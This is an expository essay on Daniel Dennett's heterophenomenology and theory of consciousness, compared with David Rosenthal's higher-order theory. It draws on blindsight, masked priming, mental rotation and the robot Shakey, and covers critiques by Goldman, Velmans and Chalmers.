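# Dennett's heterophenomenology and his account of consciousness, compared with higher-order theories

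## The problem and the vocabulary

Heterophenomenology is a method for studying consciousness that the philosopher Daniel Dennett first defended in 1982. An investigator collects what people say about their experience and treats it as evidence of what they believe about that experience, leaving open whether those beliefs are true. In his own theory of consciousness, Dennett rejected the ordinary notion of an inner show of felt qualities and held that a content is conscious to the degree that it influences other processes in the brain. Higher-order theorists, above all David Rosenthal, agree with much of this, but they think a mental state is conscious when its subject is aware of being in it. Other philosophers believe that both accounts fail to explain why experience feels as it does, which they consider the main problem.

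Blindsight is a useful case for comparing these views. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes, can leave a person blind in one region of the visual field. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, describes a typical exchange. An experimenter shows a vertical line in the blind region and asks what the patient saw, and the patient answers "Nothing." When pressed to guess between vertical and horizontal, he correctly says "Vertical." Rosenthal (2025), in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, says such forced guesses are typically more than 80% accurate, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

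The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, who coined the word "blindsight", studied a patient known as DB. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that when DB guessed where a light had flashed by moving his eyes there, his eye movements matched its position only weakly. When he reached for the place with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger stimuli. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance. But patients with blindsight make little use of what they can guess. They can choose from a short list when asked, but Block repeats an example, with a warning about its poetic licence, in which a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in his blind field.

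Dennett would take the patient's "Nothing" as evidence that he believes he had no visual experience of the line, and would add that there is no further experience hidden behind that belief. A higher-order theorist would say that the patient is in a visual state that carries information about the line but is not aware of being in it, and that his denial is good evidence that he lacks this awareness. Someone who believes in an explanatory gap would take the denial as fallible evidence that there was nothing it was like for the patient to register the line, and would say that even a complete account of the damaged pathways would not explain why intact ones produce any feeling at all.

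Some researchers doubt that blindsight patients are right when they deny seeing anything. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the standard results in two experiments with a patient called GR, and interpreted the outcome of a third as a sign of conscious but badly degraded vision. By contrast, LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study*, cite studies in which blindsight looks unlike ordinary faint vision, because patients are worse at detecting a stimulus than their success in forced choices would suggest. GR is only one patient, and others differ in what they report. Some claim to be completely unaware of the stimulus, while others, as *Unconscious knowledge* notes, report an awareness that is not visual. The philosophical question arises as long as some patients sincerely report no awareness.

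### Kinds of consciousness

Much of the vocabulary comes from attempts to say what the blindsight patient lacks. Block's 1995 paper distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, and a state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, hearing and having pains. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not make speech a requirement, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states.

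On these definitions, the patient is neither phenomenally conscious nor access-conscious of the line. Information about the line influences his guess, but he cannot reason from that information until he has heard his own answer and believed it, and Block defines access so that such guesses do not count. Real blindsight therefore cannot show that either kind of consciousness occurs without the other. Block imagines a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself. The knowledge that there is an X in his blind field just comes to him, and he can reason from it and act on it, yet he says that it is not like seeing. The visual information would then be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. Block's example of phenomenal consciousness without access is a person deep in conversation who hears a pneumatic drill outside the window all morning but notices it only at noon.

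Neither example is neutral. Dennett denied that there are two kinds of consciousness, and saw only differences in how rich a content is and how much influence it has. Block takes the patient's word that phenomenal consciousness is missing, and says that this is an assumption. He has to assume it because, by his own account, the ability to report is a practical guide to access. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, some philosophers reject this assumption and hold that blindsight involves phenomenally conscious perceptions that the patients are unaware of having. If that is possible, a patient's sincere answer of "Nothing" does not settle whether there was an experience.

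Rosenthal begins from a different set of distinctions, which he and Weisberg lay out in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*. Creature consciousness is being awake and responsive to sensory input, rather than asleep or in a coma, and the blindsight patient plainly has it. Transitive consciousness is being conscious *of* something, by sensing it or thinking of it as present. State consciousness is the property that a conscious thought or perception has and an unconscious one lacks. It is a property of mental states, whereas the other two are properties of a person or animal.

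Whether the patient is transitively conscious of the line depends on how the term is defined. If being conscious of a thing requires perceiving it consciously, he is not. If any perception counts, he is conscious of the line through a state that is not itself conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that this choice causes confusion and suggests avoiding the term. Rosenthal needs it, however, because he explains state consciousness in terms of transitive consciousness, holding that a conscious state is one that its subject is conscious of being in. This explanation would be circular if being conscious of something already required a conscious state.

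Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness one sees in a tomato or the itchiness of an itch. This definition assumes little, but philosophers have often added that qualia are private to their owner, intrinsic (a matter of what the experience is in itself, whatever it causes or represents), impossible to put into words and directly known. Dennett attacked qualia in this stronger sense, and much of the dispute over whether he "denied consciousness" is about whether anything worth calling qualia remains without these added properties.

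A zombie, in philosophy, is an imagined being that is physically or functionally identical to a person but has no phenomenal consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that one can easily conceive of a being that duplicates a person atom for atom but lacks consciousness. Block's example is a robot that performs the same computations as a person but whose silicon brain does not support experience. Chalmers's version is the stronger one, because a materialist who thinks experience depends on biology could accept that Block's robot is possible and still reject Chalmers's duplicate.

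The explanatory gap is the apparent failure of physical or functional facts to explain why a state feels as it does. Block illustrates it with a proposal by Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who suggested that brain oscillations at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. If they are right, the brain may use these oscillations to bind the redness and the squareness of a red square into one object. But nobody can say why the oscillations should make seeing red feel like anything, or why 110 hertz would not work just as well. Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that such intuitions reflect present ignorance, since nobody can really imagine what a finished science would explain.

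Taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something means interpreting and predicting it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An experimenter who hears "Nothing" and concludes that the patient believes he saw nothing has taken this stance. It does not commit the experimenter to any view of what beliefs are made of. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, compares beliefs to centres of mass and the Equator, which are useful to theorists although nobody expects to find them as physical objects. The stance also does not require consciousness, since a person can act on beliefs and desires while being quite unaware of them.

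### Reports of experience in psychology

Psychologists disagreed about how far to trust people's reports about their own minds long before Dennett. Early in the twentieth century, several laboratories relied on trained observers who described their mental life under controlled conditions. Oswald Külpe and his students at Würzburg reported finding thoughts that came with no mental image. *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* describes how Wilhelm Wundt at Leipzig and Edward Titchener at Cornell disputed this on different grounds. A laboratory could always blame a contrary report on careless or badly prepared observers, and no outsider could inspect the thought in question. Even Titchener (1912), in *The Schema of Introspection*, conceded that the word "introspection" had become "highly equivocal" and that the procedure it named might be "wholly imaginary".

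A year later John Watson proposed that psychology should study only observable events, stimuli and responses. His movement, behaviourism, kept subjective experience out of much of experimental psychology for the first half of the century. It had less influence on doctors. According to LeDoux and colleagues, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of awake epileptic patients in the 1930s and 1940s and asked them what they experienced. From the 1950s cognitive psychologists began studying mental processes again and, with some embarrassment, went back to using subjective reports. George Miller and two co-authors wrote in 1960 that they paid attention to what people told them about their ideas and plans, and that when they had stopped laughing they called themselves "subjective behaviorists".

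That is the textbook story, and Costall (2006), in *'Introspectionism' and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, argues that most of it is myth. In his account, introspection never dominated scientific psychology and never disappeared, and objective experiments were common well before Watson. He quotes a psychologist writing in 1931, at the height of behaviourism: "Objective work continued; introspective work continued." Costall is probably right that the breaks were less clean than in the textbook story, but the way psychologists could use a subject's report did change. An introspectionist used it as an observation of the mind, much as an astronomer uses a sighting of a planet. A later experimenter could use it as behaviour to study alongside reaction times and error rates.

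Weiskrantz's work is a good example of the later practice. After each forced choice, the patient pressed what Weiskrantz called a commentary key to indicate whether he had consciously seen the stimulus or was answering on some other basis. LeDoux and colleagues point out that this went against the norms of visual psychophysics at the time. Without the keys, Weiskrantz would have had a record of good guesses but no systematic record of the patient's denials of having seen the stimulus, which make those guesses puzzling.

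The philosophical positions took shape over the same years. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett separated what a person thinks and feels from what he called subpersonal events in the brain. He set out heterophenomenology in a 1982 paper. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) named the explanatory gap and recast an older argument that the mind is not physical as an argument about the limits of explanation. David Armstrong had suggested a higher-order theory in 1968, in which people perceive their own conscious states. This comparison mostly concerns Rosenthal's version, in *Two Concepts of Consciousness* (1986), which replaced inner perception with thought. Dennett's fullest statement, *Consciousness Explained*, followed in 1991. Reviewers worried that it moved back towards behaviourism, and Dennett (1993) replied in *Caveat Emptor* that he offered it as a product of cognitive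 science.

Dennett and Rosenthal first talked at length about consciousness in Bielefeld in the spring of 1990, and they answered each other in print for decades. Dennett died in April 2024. Rosenthal's reply to Dennett's last challenge to him came out in 2025, and Rosenthal writes that he regrets Dennett could not see it. The wider debate continues, and in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2026) still presents blindsight as a case that such theories readily explain.

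### Dennett's method and Dennett's theory

Readers often confuse Dennett's two proposals, partly because he defended both in the same book. Heterophenomenology is a way of gathering data. Dennett insisted that it is "nothing new", only a description of what careful psychologists already do with human subjects, and he meant it to be neutral between theories of what is going on inside them. His theory of consciousness, by contrast, holds that for a content to be conscious is for it to have certain effects on memory, speech and other behaviour. It implies that qualia, as traditionally conceived, do not exist.

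One can accept Dennett's method and reject his theory of consciousness, and Rosenthal comes close to doing so. He calls verbal reports the "gold standard" for finding out whether a person's mental state is conscious, and he agrees with Dennett that investigators detect a state through its effects. But he denies that being conscious consists in having those effects. He says that most conscious states come and go without affecting behaviour, and that many are too brief even to leave a memory. Similarly, fever is good evidence of infection, but an infection is not a high temperature. Dennett would reply that consciousness differs from infection because nothing remains to be found once one has all its effects, but this reply relies on his theory rather than his method.

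The distinction between method and theory also affects what critics have to show. Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, introduces the method together with Dennett's view that qualia such as redness and itchiness do not really exist. Someone who finds that view incredible has a reason to reject the theory, but would need a further reason to reject the method, for instance that a record of people's beliefs about their experience leaves out evidence that a science of consciousness needs. Block and Dennett could agree on every entry in the record of a blindsight patient's trials, including guesses and key presses, and still disagree about whether the patient is missing one thing or two.

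## How heterophenomenology turns reports into data

"Heterophenomenology" means phenomenology, the description of experience, applied to someone other than oneself. Dennett places the method at the top of a scale of ways to investigate minds. The scale begins with experiments on anaesthetised animals, followed by experiments on awake ones. Next come experiments that treat human subjects much like laboratory rats, training them with small rewards and telling them as little as possible. At the top, subjects talk to the experimenters, make suggestions and say what taking part is like. Dennett thought only these experiments had much hope of taking subjectivity seriously, and that they could do so without giving up the rules of ordinary experimental science.

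### From sounds to beliefs

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett describes a typical experiment step by step. The experimenters make video, sound and brain-wave recordings of the whole session, and anything they fail to record does not count as data. Three trained stenographers, each working alone, then type up what the subject said, because experimenters who did the typing themselves might hear what they hoped to hear. Where the transcripts disagree, the experimenters can discard the passage or accept the version that two of the three typed.

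Even a transcript involves some interpretation. If a subject says that a spot is moving "from reft to light", a stenographer will type "from left to right", perhaps without noticing. This correction requires knowing English and guessing what the speaker meant, and nobody could correct a recording of pig grunts in the same way. But the stenographer does not have to assume that the speaker is conscious, or even that the speaker understands the words. A stenographer could also make a good transcript of a parrot or a speech synthesiser.

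The experimenter next reads the transcript as a series of speech acts, such as assertions, questions and requests. This requires taking the intentional stance, which means treating the subject as someone who says things for reasons. Subjects may say something because the listener would like to hear it, so experimenters tell them to say whatever they believe and try not to reveal what result they hope for. If these precautions work, the best way for a subject to cooperate is to say what he thinks.

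Button presses become speech acts by prior agreement. An experimenter might tell the subject to press a button when two figures appear superimposed. By pressing it, the subject then asserts that they appear superimposed at that moment. Weiskrantz's commentary keys worked this way. The advantage of a button is that the experimenter knows exactly what a press means and when it happened, but the meaning depends entirely on the instructions. In another experiment, the subject might press the same button as a move in a shooting game, without asserting anything.

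The experimenter infers what the subject believes from the speech acts. When it is unclear whether the subject understood a question, the experimenter can ask again, and ideally only one plausible interpretation remains. Dennett admits that this does not always work, because it assumes a single subject who is sincerely expressing his own beliefs. People with Anton's syndrome are blind but deny it, apparently sincerely, and people with hysterical blindness seem just as sincere when they complain that they cannot see. Dennett says a straightforward interview will not be enough to find out what these people are experiencing.

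### The subject as novelist

The investigator then compiles the subject's beliefs about his experience into a heterophenomenological world. Dennett compares this to reading a novel. Readers of the Sherlock Holmes stories can agree on many facts about Holmes's London, including some that Conan Doyle never states, such as the absence of jet planes. Other questions have no answer. Holmes and Watson once took the 11:10 from Waterloo to Aldershot, but it is neither true nor false that they did so on a Wednesday. The investigator likewise works out as much as the subject's words support and leaves the rest undetermined. If a line is on the screen and a blindsight patient answers "Nothing", his heterophenomenological world contains no line.

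Rival theorists can agree on a description of this world, just as two readers can agree that Holmes is cleverer than Watson without agreeing on where Conan Doyle got his ideas. In *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1993) calls the description a "pre-theoretical catalogue of phenomena". Unlike Conan Doyle, who knew he was making things up, a subject believes he is describing something real. Dennett calls subjects "unwitting creators of fiction", though he thinks what they say may turn out to be true.

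To explain how that could happen, Dennett imagines anthropologists studying a tribe that believes in a forest god called Feenoman. Some believers say he has blue eyes and others say brown. The anthropologists compile the best description they can from these accounts, without believing in Feenoman themselves. If they then found a blue-eyed man who heals the sick and swings through the trees, but who cannot fly or be in two places at once, they could reasonably conclude that the tribe had been talking about him and had some of the details wrong. But someone who found a thin violinist in Miami who hated children and never bought presents could not claim to have discovered the real Santa Claus.

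In the last stage of the method, investigators do the same for experience. They combine the catalogue of beliefs with everything they can record about the subject's brain, behaviour and surroundings, and ask what explains the beliefs. If they find brain events with enough of the properties that people attribute to their mental images, they can say that people were talking about these events. If the resemblance is slight, they can say that people were sincere but mistaken, and they must explain how the mistake arises. Dennett does not say how much resemblance is enough. This is a serious omission, because many of his critics think that no brain event could have the properties that matter most, such as the way a pain feels.

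Until then the subject has complete authority over how things seem to him. He can revise or withdraw anything he has said, and the investigator will change the record. But he has no authority over what is happening inside him. We can hear the difference between "sun" and "shun", for example, but if asked how, we can only say that one sounds like "sun" and the other like "shun". Dennett thinks that a subject who wants the investigator to believe everything he says about his experience is asking for "papal infallibility".

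The investigator takes what a speaker says very seriously in one respect, but does not extend the ordinary courtesy of believing it. Dennett imagines someone bursting into his laboratory to warn him that the building is on fire. In response, he writes down that the subject believes the building is on fire, and asks what it is like to think so. He admits that treating people this way can be "somewhat creepy".

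The same procedure applies to experiences that a subject calls ineffable. The investigator records that the subject believes he has an experience he cannot describe. A theory must then explain what the experience is and why he cannot describe it or, if the belief is false, why he holds it. A subject may insist that the experience is indescribable in principle, and not just because he lacks the words. Dennett replies that the subject is the only person in a position to describe it, so it is indescribable at least for now.

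This faithfully records the claim that something is ineffable, but very little about the thing itself. Two people could have quite different experiences and both say only that they can't describe them. An investigator can partly overcome this by asking for comparisons, such as whether the feeling is more like an itch or an ache, and whether it is the same one as yesterday. A difference between two experiences that changed none of these answers would still be missing from the catalogue, and Dennett needs a reason for thinking that leaving it out is no loss.

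### Why Dennett stops at beliefs

Levine thought it was a loss, and objected in a 1994 paper that the primary data for a theory of consciousness are "conscious experiences themselves, not merely our verbal judgments about them". Dennett replied by separating four levels. To illustrate them, suppose a woman looks at a tomato and says "It looks red to me."

- The conscious experience is whatever she undergoes when she sees the tomato.
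- Her belief about the experience is that the tomato looks red to her.
- Her verbal judgment is the assertion by which she expresses this belief.
- Her utterance is the sound she makes.

The utterance is the raw data. An investigator interprets it as a verbal judgment and infers the belief, and Dennett thinks the investigator should stop there. Levine wants the data to include the experience too. Dennett argues against this by considering the two ways in which a person's experiences and beliefs could fail to match.

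The woman might have experiences that she does not believe she has. Dennett says these are as inaccessible to her as to anyone else, so Levine's approach provides no more usable data than his own. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) adds that if she even suspected she was having such an experience, she could say so, and her suspicion would go into the record. She might also believe in experiences that she does not have. Then a theory has to explain her belief, because there is no experience to explain. Anyone who admits to being fallible about his own experience must accept that this could happen, however rarely. An investigator who collects beliefs therefore misses nothing the subject could have told him and avoids including experiences that never occurred.

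The argument is strongest when people believe they have experiences that they do not have. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett asks readers to look straight ahead while a playing card moves in from the edge of their view. Most people are surprised that they cannot identify the card until it is almost directly in front of them. Many would have said beforehand that they saw colour and detail across their whole visual field. A scientist who accepted that report as a fact about their experience might search the brain for a detailed picture that does not exist. It would make more sense to ask why people believe they see so much.

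These people may not be wrong about their experience, though. Dennett himself thinks they infer that colour and detail are present across their whole view at once, because they notice no gaps and find colour and detail wherever they look. They may have overestimated only how well they could identify a card. Even if the example works, it concerns only false beliefs. When a belief about an experience is true, both the belief and the experience exist, and Levine can reasonably expect a theory to explain both.

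Dennett's treatment of experiences that the subject does not believe in has a different weakness. An experience that nobody can detect now cannot be among the data with which an investigation begins, but scientists might still find out about it later. Dennett argues similarly against behaviourism that scientists have good theories of black holes and genes, although neither is among the data of science. An unnoticed experience might affect how fast a person responds, what mistakes she makes or what happens in her brain, and Dennett's full set of data includes all of these. He has a good argument for starting with beliefs, but it does not establish his theory's implication, which defenders of overflow deny, that people have no experiences beyond those they believe they have.

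### Never conscious, or conscious and forgotten?

Masked priming, a standard technique in psychology, is a good test of whether science can learn about experiences that a subject does not report. An experimenter flashes a word, called the prime, on a screen and very quickly follows it with a "mask", such as a blank or patterned rectangle. The subject then does another task, which in Dennett's example is to complete a word beginning with "fri". Subjects are more likely to choose "frigid" if the prime was "cold", and "fright" or "frightened" if it was "scared". Yet both groups sincerely say that they saw only a blank rectangle before the word they had to complete. Dennett says that hundreds of experiments have found such effects.

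One explanation is that subjects are briefly conscious of the prime, but the mask makes them forget it at once. The other is that their brains extract information from the prime, but the mask stops them from becoming conscious of it. The subjects would say the same thing either way, and they cannot settle the question by thinking harder about what they saw. Dennett tells them to speak up if they notice even a hint of the prime, because the experimenter may have got the timing wrong. If they notice nothing, the investigator records a world in which no prime appeared. This record is correct on both explanations because it describes how things seemed to the subject.

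Dennett does not conclude that the question is meaningless. He suggests that scientists might develop a theory, well confirmed in other situations, about which discriminations require consciousness. Suppose that subjects could discriminate a certain feature under a mask, and that in all other circumstances only people who were conscious of that feature could do so. This would be "a (fairly) good reason" for thinking that the masked subjects had been conscious of it and then forgotten. The subjects would first learn of this experience from the theory.

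It would be only a fairly good reason, because the masked case might be an exception to the rule. The reasoning also risks being circular. To establish that only conscious subjects can discriminate a feature, scientists must first decide who was conscious in the other experiments, mostly by relying on reports. But a subject in one of those experiments who denied seeing the feature might also have seen it and forgotten. Dennett says that the theorist has to start from everyday assumptions about what people are conscious of and adjust them gradually. He would dismiss a theory on which most people are conscious for a few seconds a day, but he would let a theory that made good predictions overturn much of common sense. He also allows that scientists may find the question badly posed, and his own theory goes further in that direction.

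If scientists found that masked subjects see the prime and then forget it, they would have evidence of an experience that those subjects sincerely denied having. Dennett says this would be "a triumph of third-person science", because nobody would have found it by introspection. That seems right, and it also means that scientists can study an experience even when the subject doesn't believe it happened. Levine could therefore accept Dennett's rules for gathering evidence and still maintain that the evidence is about experiences, and that beliefs are only one way to learn about them.

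### Mental rotation and the robot Shakey

People also have beliefs about how they carry out mental tasks, and experimenters can test some of these. Dennett describes an experiment in which Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971) showed people pairs of line drawings. Subjects pressed one button if the drawings showed the same object from different angles and another if they showed different objects. Most said they solved the problem by turning one figure in their "mind's eye" to see whether it would fit the other. The experimenters varied the angle between the figures and found that response times increased almost linearly with it. Practised subjects rotated their images at about 60 degrees per second, so a pair 120 degrees apart took about a second longer than a pair 60 degrees apart.

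The subjects' description fits this result well, since turning a real object further at a constant speed takes proportionately longer. But the result does not show that a picture was turning in anyone's brain. A computer could store the figure as a list of coordinates and change them in small steps, and it too would take longer over larger angles. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn and others soon proposed other explanations of the response times, and the issue was still open three decades later. In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) complained that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained what is special about reasoning with images. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, people traditionally believed that picture-like representations caused visual imagery, but this is no longer universally accepted.

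Dennett treats the experiment as an example of heterophenomenology. Subjects always say that they are rotating images, and he argues that psychologists would not have needed the experiments if they had been willing to trust these reports. This doesn't quite follow, because one could believe the subjects and still want to know how fast they rotated the images. But the dispute with Pylyshyn shows that psychologists could agree about what subjects say while disagreeing about whether anything like an image is involved.

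Dennett uses a robot called Shakey to explain how this could be in doubt. Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey in the late 1960s. It was a box on wheels with a television camera and a radio link to a large computer, and it could carry out typed commands such as pushing a box off a platform. Its program told boxes from pyramids by turning the camera's picture into a line drawing and classifying the corners. In Dennett's simplified version, a corner where lines meet in a Y shape means the object is a box, because a pyramid doesn't show one from any angle.

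Observers could follow Shakey's image processing on a monitor, where a grainy picture of a box became sharper and white lines appeared along its edges. But unplugging the monitor would have made no difference to Shakey, because the computer worked only on strings of zeros and ones. If the camera's picture is a grid of 100 by 100 dots, each frame is a string of 10,000 digits. A vertical edge between a dark area and a light one is a change from mostly zeros to mostly ones that recurs every 100 digits, and a program can search for that pattern. Dennett points out that the "images" inside the computer had no size or colour and faced in no direction.

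The real Shakey could not talk about any of this, so Dennett imagines combining it with SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program, which answered questions about imaginary blocks, mostly using ready-made sentences. If someone asked the improved robot how it tells boxes from pyramids, its designers could have it answer that it searches long strings of digits for certain patterns, that it draws white lines around things in its mind's eye and looks at the corners, or only that some things just look boxy. Dennett thinks each answer would be true in its own way, because they describe the same process in different amounts of detail.

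Of the robot's answers, the one about white lines is most like a human report of mental imagery. The computer's operations on the digits correspond, step by step, to drawing lines and inspecting them, although it contains no lines and no eye to look at them. Dennett would therefore count the answer as an apt metaphor. But the designers could also make the robot say that it carves a block of mental clay with an internal chisel and checks whether a little man can sit on the result, even though nothing in the program corresponds to this. A heterophenomenologist who had only the robot's words would record both answers as beliefs about what it was doing, and would have to examine the program to find out which was nearer the truth.

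People give both kinds of answer. Shepard and Metzler's response times are evidence that talk of rotating an image is at least a good metaphor, and Dennett cites later imagery research that also supports this. But he also thinks that people often confabulate, filling gaps with guesses and mistaking their own theorising for observation. Someone can be completely sincere and still have no idea how he does something. The *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* makes a similar complaint, that even eloquent descriptions of mental processes rarely agree with one another or with how people perform.

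But all of Shakey's answers are about how it performs a task. A critic could agree that people are poor judges of the mechanisms in their own brains and still think they are much better judges of whether they are in pain or whether a tomato looks red to them. The robot example gives no reason to doubt this, since Dennett can describe everything Shakey does without supposing that it has experiences to be wrong about.

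### What the method excludes

Since almost any experiment with a talking subject seems to qualify as heterophenomenology, the consciousness researcher Anthony Jack asked Dennett what the method would rule out. Dennett answered "lone-wolf autophenomenology", in which the investigator is his own only subject and offers his findings as evidence. Scientists may, and often should, try out their own apparatus to see what it feels like or to check for something they have overlooked. But they must then repeat the experiment under proper controls, on subjects who do not know what the scientists hope to find. If a researcher becomes convinced, through long attention to her own experience, that consciousness has some feature nobody has noticed, her conviction is a datum that someone should explain, but other scientists should not assume that it is true.

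Dennett adopts this rule because the alternative, relying on introspection, has a poor record. Descartes wrote his *Meditations* in the first person and expected readers to find the same things in their own minds, and Locke, Berkeley and Hume assumed much the same. Yet philosophers who rely on introspection continue to contradict each other. Dennett thinks this is probably because introspection involves a good deal of amateur theorising. He considers it less likely that people's inner lives differ and that each philosopher describes his own correctly but wrongly assumes everyone else's is similar. On either explanation, one person's testimony is not enough to support a claim about everyone.

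To show how little people know about their own experience, Dennett lists five strange effects and warns that he has made up at least one. They include a patch that looks both red and green all over, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever, and a herb that makes one's own language sound foreign. He later admits that he invented the herb, which few readers could have picked out by introspection. But the list tests whether people can predict experiences they have never had. Someone who fails might still describe his present experience accurately, so the example supports doing experiments more than it supports doubting what people say during them.

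The rule allows studies of a single patient, such as DB or GR, because the patient and the investigator are different people and others can repeat the tests. It also allows long interviews about what something is like. Dennett suggests that training subjects, despite its uneven history, might help them express more of what they experience, and that experimenters could let subjects control the timing of what they see. Some researchers say that investigators must share the kind of experience they study, which might mean that only a musician could study how musicians hear. Dennett proposes having both musicians and non-musicians do the research and comparing their results.

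Dennett is more suspicious of proposals that experimenter and subject should build deep trust. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to cues that his questioners gave without realising it. A sympathetic interviewer can mislead a human subject in much the same way, and the two may convince each other of something that disappears under proper testing. Dennett therefore wants experimenters to be friendly but to follow the usual practice of not letting subjects know too much about what the experiment is meant to show.

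## Objections to the method's neutrality, and Dennett's replies

Dennett presented heterophenomenology as a way of collecting evidence that people with very different theories of consciousness could share. His critics say either that scientists do not work this way or that the method takes sides. Dennett thought the burden of proof was on them, because none had pointed to any data his method could not reach.

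### Do scientists believe their subjects?

Alvin Goldman's objection grew out of a puzzle about scientific evidence. On a traditional view, evidence must come from methods that different investigators can use and that lead them to agree. Introspection seems to fail this test, since no one can introspect another person's mind. Yet cognitive scientists regularly rely on introspective reports, especially when they study consciousness, as Goldman (1997) noted in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*. He later told Dennett that these scientists are therefore not agnostic about what their subjects say. He allowed that Dennett might be recommending how they should work rather than describing how they do.

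Dennett rejected this option. He said he would play the reformer if he had to, but that agnosticism is so much a part of ordinary practice that Goldman had overlooked it. One of his examples is signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s. Suppose a listener has to say whether she heard a faint tone. Her answer depends on both how well she hears and how sure she likes to be before saying yes. Experimenters separate the two by including silent trials and counting false alarms. A bold listener might say yes on 84% of the trials with a tone and 16% of the silent ones, while a cautious listener says yes on 50% and 2%. To calculate d′, the usual measure of sensitivity, experimenters convert each percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve and subtract the value for silent trials from the value for trials with a tone. The result is about 2 for both listeners,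 so they hear equally well, although the bold one reports far more tones.

Another of Dennett's examples is research on illusions. If people say that one of two equal figures looks larger, researchers take this judgment as their data and try to explain it. They don't suppose that there are two images of different sizes in the brain. Dennett agreed that these researchers rely on what people believe about how things seem to them, and said that his method asks for this.

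Dennett's examples show that psychologists refuse to take a "yes" at face value or to let subjects decide what is happening in their brains, but they are less convincing about experience. Weiskrantz's conclusion that DB could tell shapes apart without seeing them relied on DB's denials being true. If Weiskrantz had recorded only that DB believed he saw nothing, he would have had a puzzling set of good guesses from someone who believed he couldn't see the shapes, but no case of unconscious vision. Dennett can say that Weiskrantz drew this conclusion after the neutral stage was over. That is a fair answer, but it concedes much of Goldman's point, because most researchers stop being agnostic when they interpret reports, even if they may be agnostic when they write them down.

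### Critical phenomenology

Max Velmans proposed critical phenomenology, a method in which investigators assume that people really have conscious experiences and accept what they say about them unless there is a specific reason for doubt. A report can still be wrong or incomplete, and a brain scan may lead an investigator to reinterpret it. But Velmans thinks that accounts from the subject's point of view and accounts of brain and behaviour complement each other, and that neither can replace the other. He also thinks that investigators draw on their own experiences whenever they describe someone else.

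David Chalmers believed that most scientists in the field already took this attitude. Dennett challenged Chalmers and Velmans to describe an experiment that critical phenomenology would allow and heterophenomenology would forbid. In an email exchange published as *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology: A Dialogue with Dan Dennett* (Velmans 2001), Velmans asked in return for a reputable experiment that did not count as critical phenomenology. Neither produced an example that satisfied the other.

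Chalmers, in a reply that Dennett quotes, conceded that there was no such experiment. Whenever Chalmers calls a report a guide to experience, Dennett can call it data about a belief, and vice versa. Chalmers said the difference is in how people interpret the results. If patients rate their back pain at 7 out of 10 before taking a drug and at 3 afterwards, a critical phenomenologist takes this as evidence that the pain has lessened. A heterophenomenologist records that the patients believe it has lessened and looks for the cause of the belief. Both could use the same questionnaire and placebo, and recommend the same drug.

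Velmans thought pain research was a good counterexample to Dennett's view. The medical database Medline listed more than 148,000 publications on pain and its relief between 1966 and 1998. Even in 2005, researchers had no valid physiological measure of how much pain someone felt, and relied on rating scales and questionnaires. Velmans asked why people spend so much money on removing the felt qualities of pain if they are only false beliefs, and how aspirin could remove a false belief.

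The question about aspirin is fairly easy to answer. Glasses can remove a false belief that a distant sign is blank, and aspirin might similarly stop the bodily process that causes both the distress and the belief that one is in pain. Rating scales collect reports, so they comply with Dennett's rules. But Velmans is right that people take aspirin because the pain hurts, not to change an opinion. A description of the research that mentions only their beliefs leaves out the reason for doing it.

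Dennett protested in the emails that he had never doubted the reality of experience, only claims about its nature. A person can deny that tuberculosis is possession by evil spirits without denying that the disease exists. Likewise, he accepted the bright appearance of the sun and the smell of new-mown grass, but not the intrinsic properties that philosophers attribute to them when they call them qualia. Velmans asked what would remain of consciousness without its phenomenal qualities. Dennett answered that what remained was the set of functions that a zombie and a "so-called conscious person" share. He was willing to call his method critical phenomenology if Velmans would be explicitly neutral about zombies.

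Velmans replied that science often replaces theories, but that a better understanding of a phenomenon does not usually make the phenomenon go away. Doctors stopped blaming coughs on evil spirits, for example, but people still cough. Dennett could agree with this. The two disagree about whether the felt quality of a pain is like the cough, which a theory has to explain, or like the spirits, which were part of a bad explanation that people mistook for something they observed. Velmans assumes the first. Dennett's method officially leaves the question open, although his answer about zombies makes it clear that he expected the second.

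Chalmers also complained that heterophenomenology makes the debate about unconscious perception almost empty. Psychologists argue about whether verbal reports or successful discriminations are the better guide to what someone consciously perceives. Chalmers objected that, on Dennett's view, there would be little to say except that some brain states support verbal reports and others support discriminations. Dennett replied with the example of masked priming, where his method leaves open whether subjects saw the prime and forgot it. He added that scientists would need a successful theory to know what they mean by "the experiences themselves", as distinct from what people take their experiences to be, whereas Velmans and Chalmers think they already know this from having experiences.

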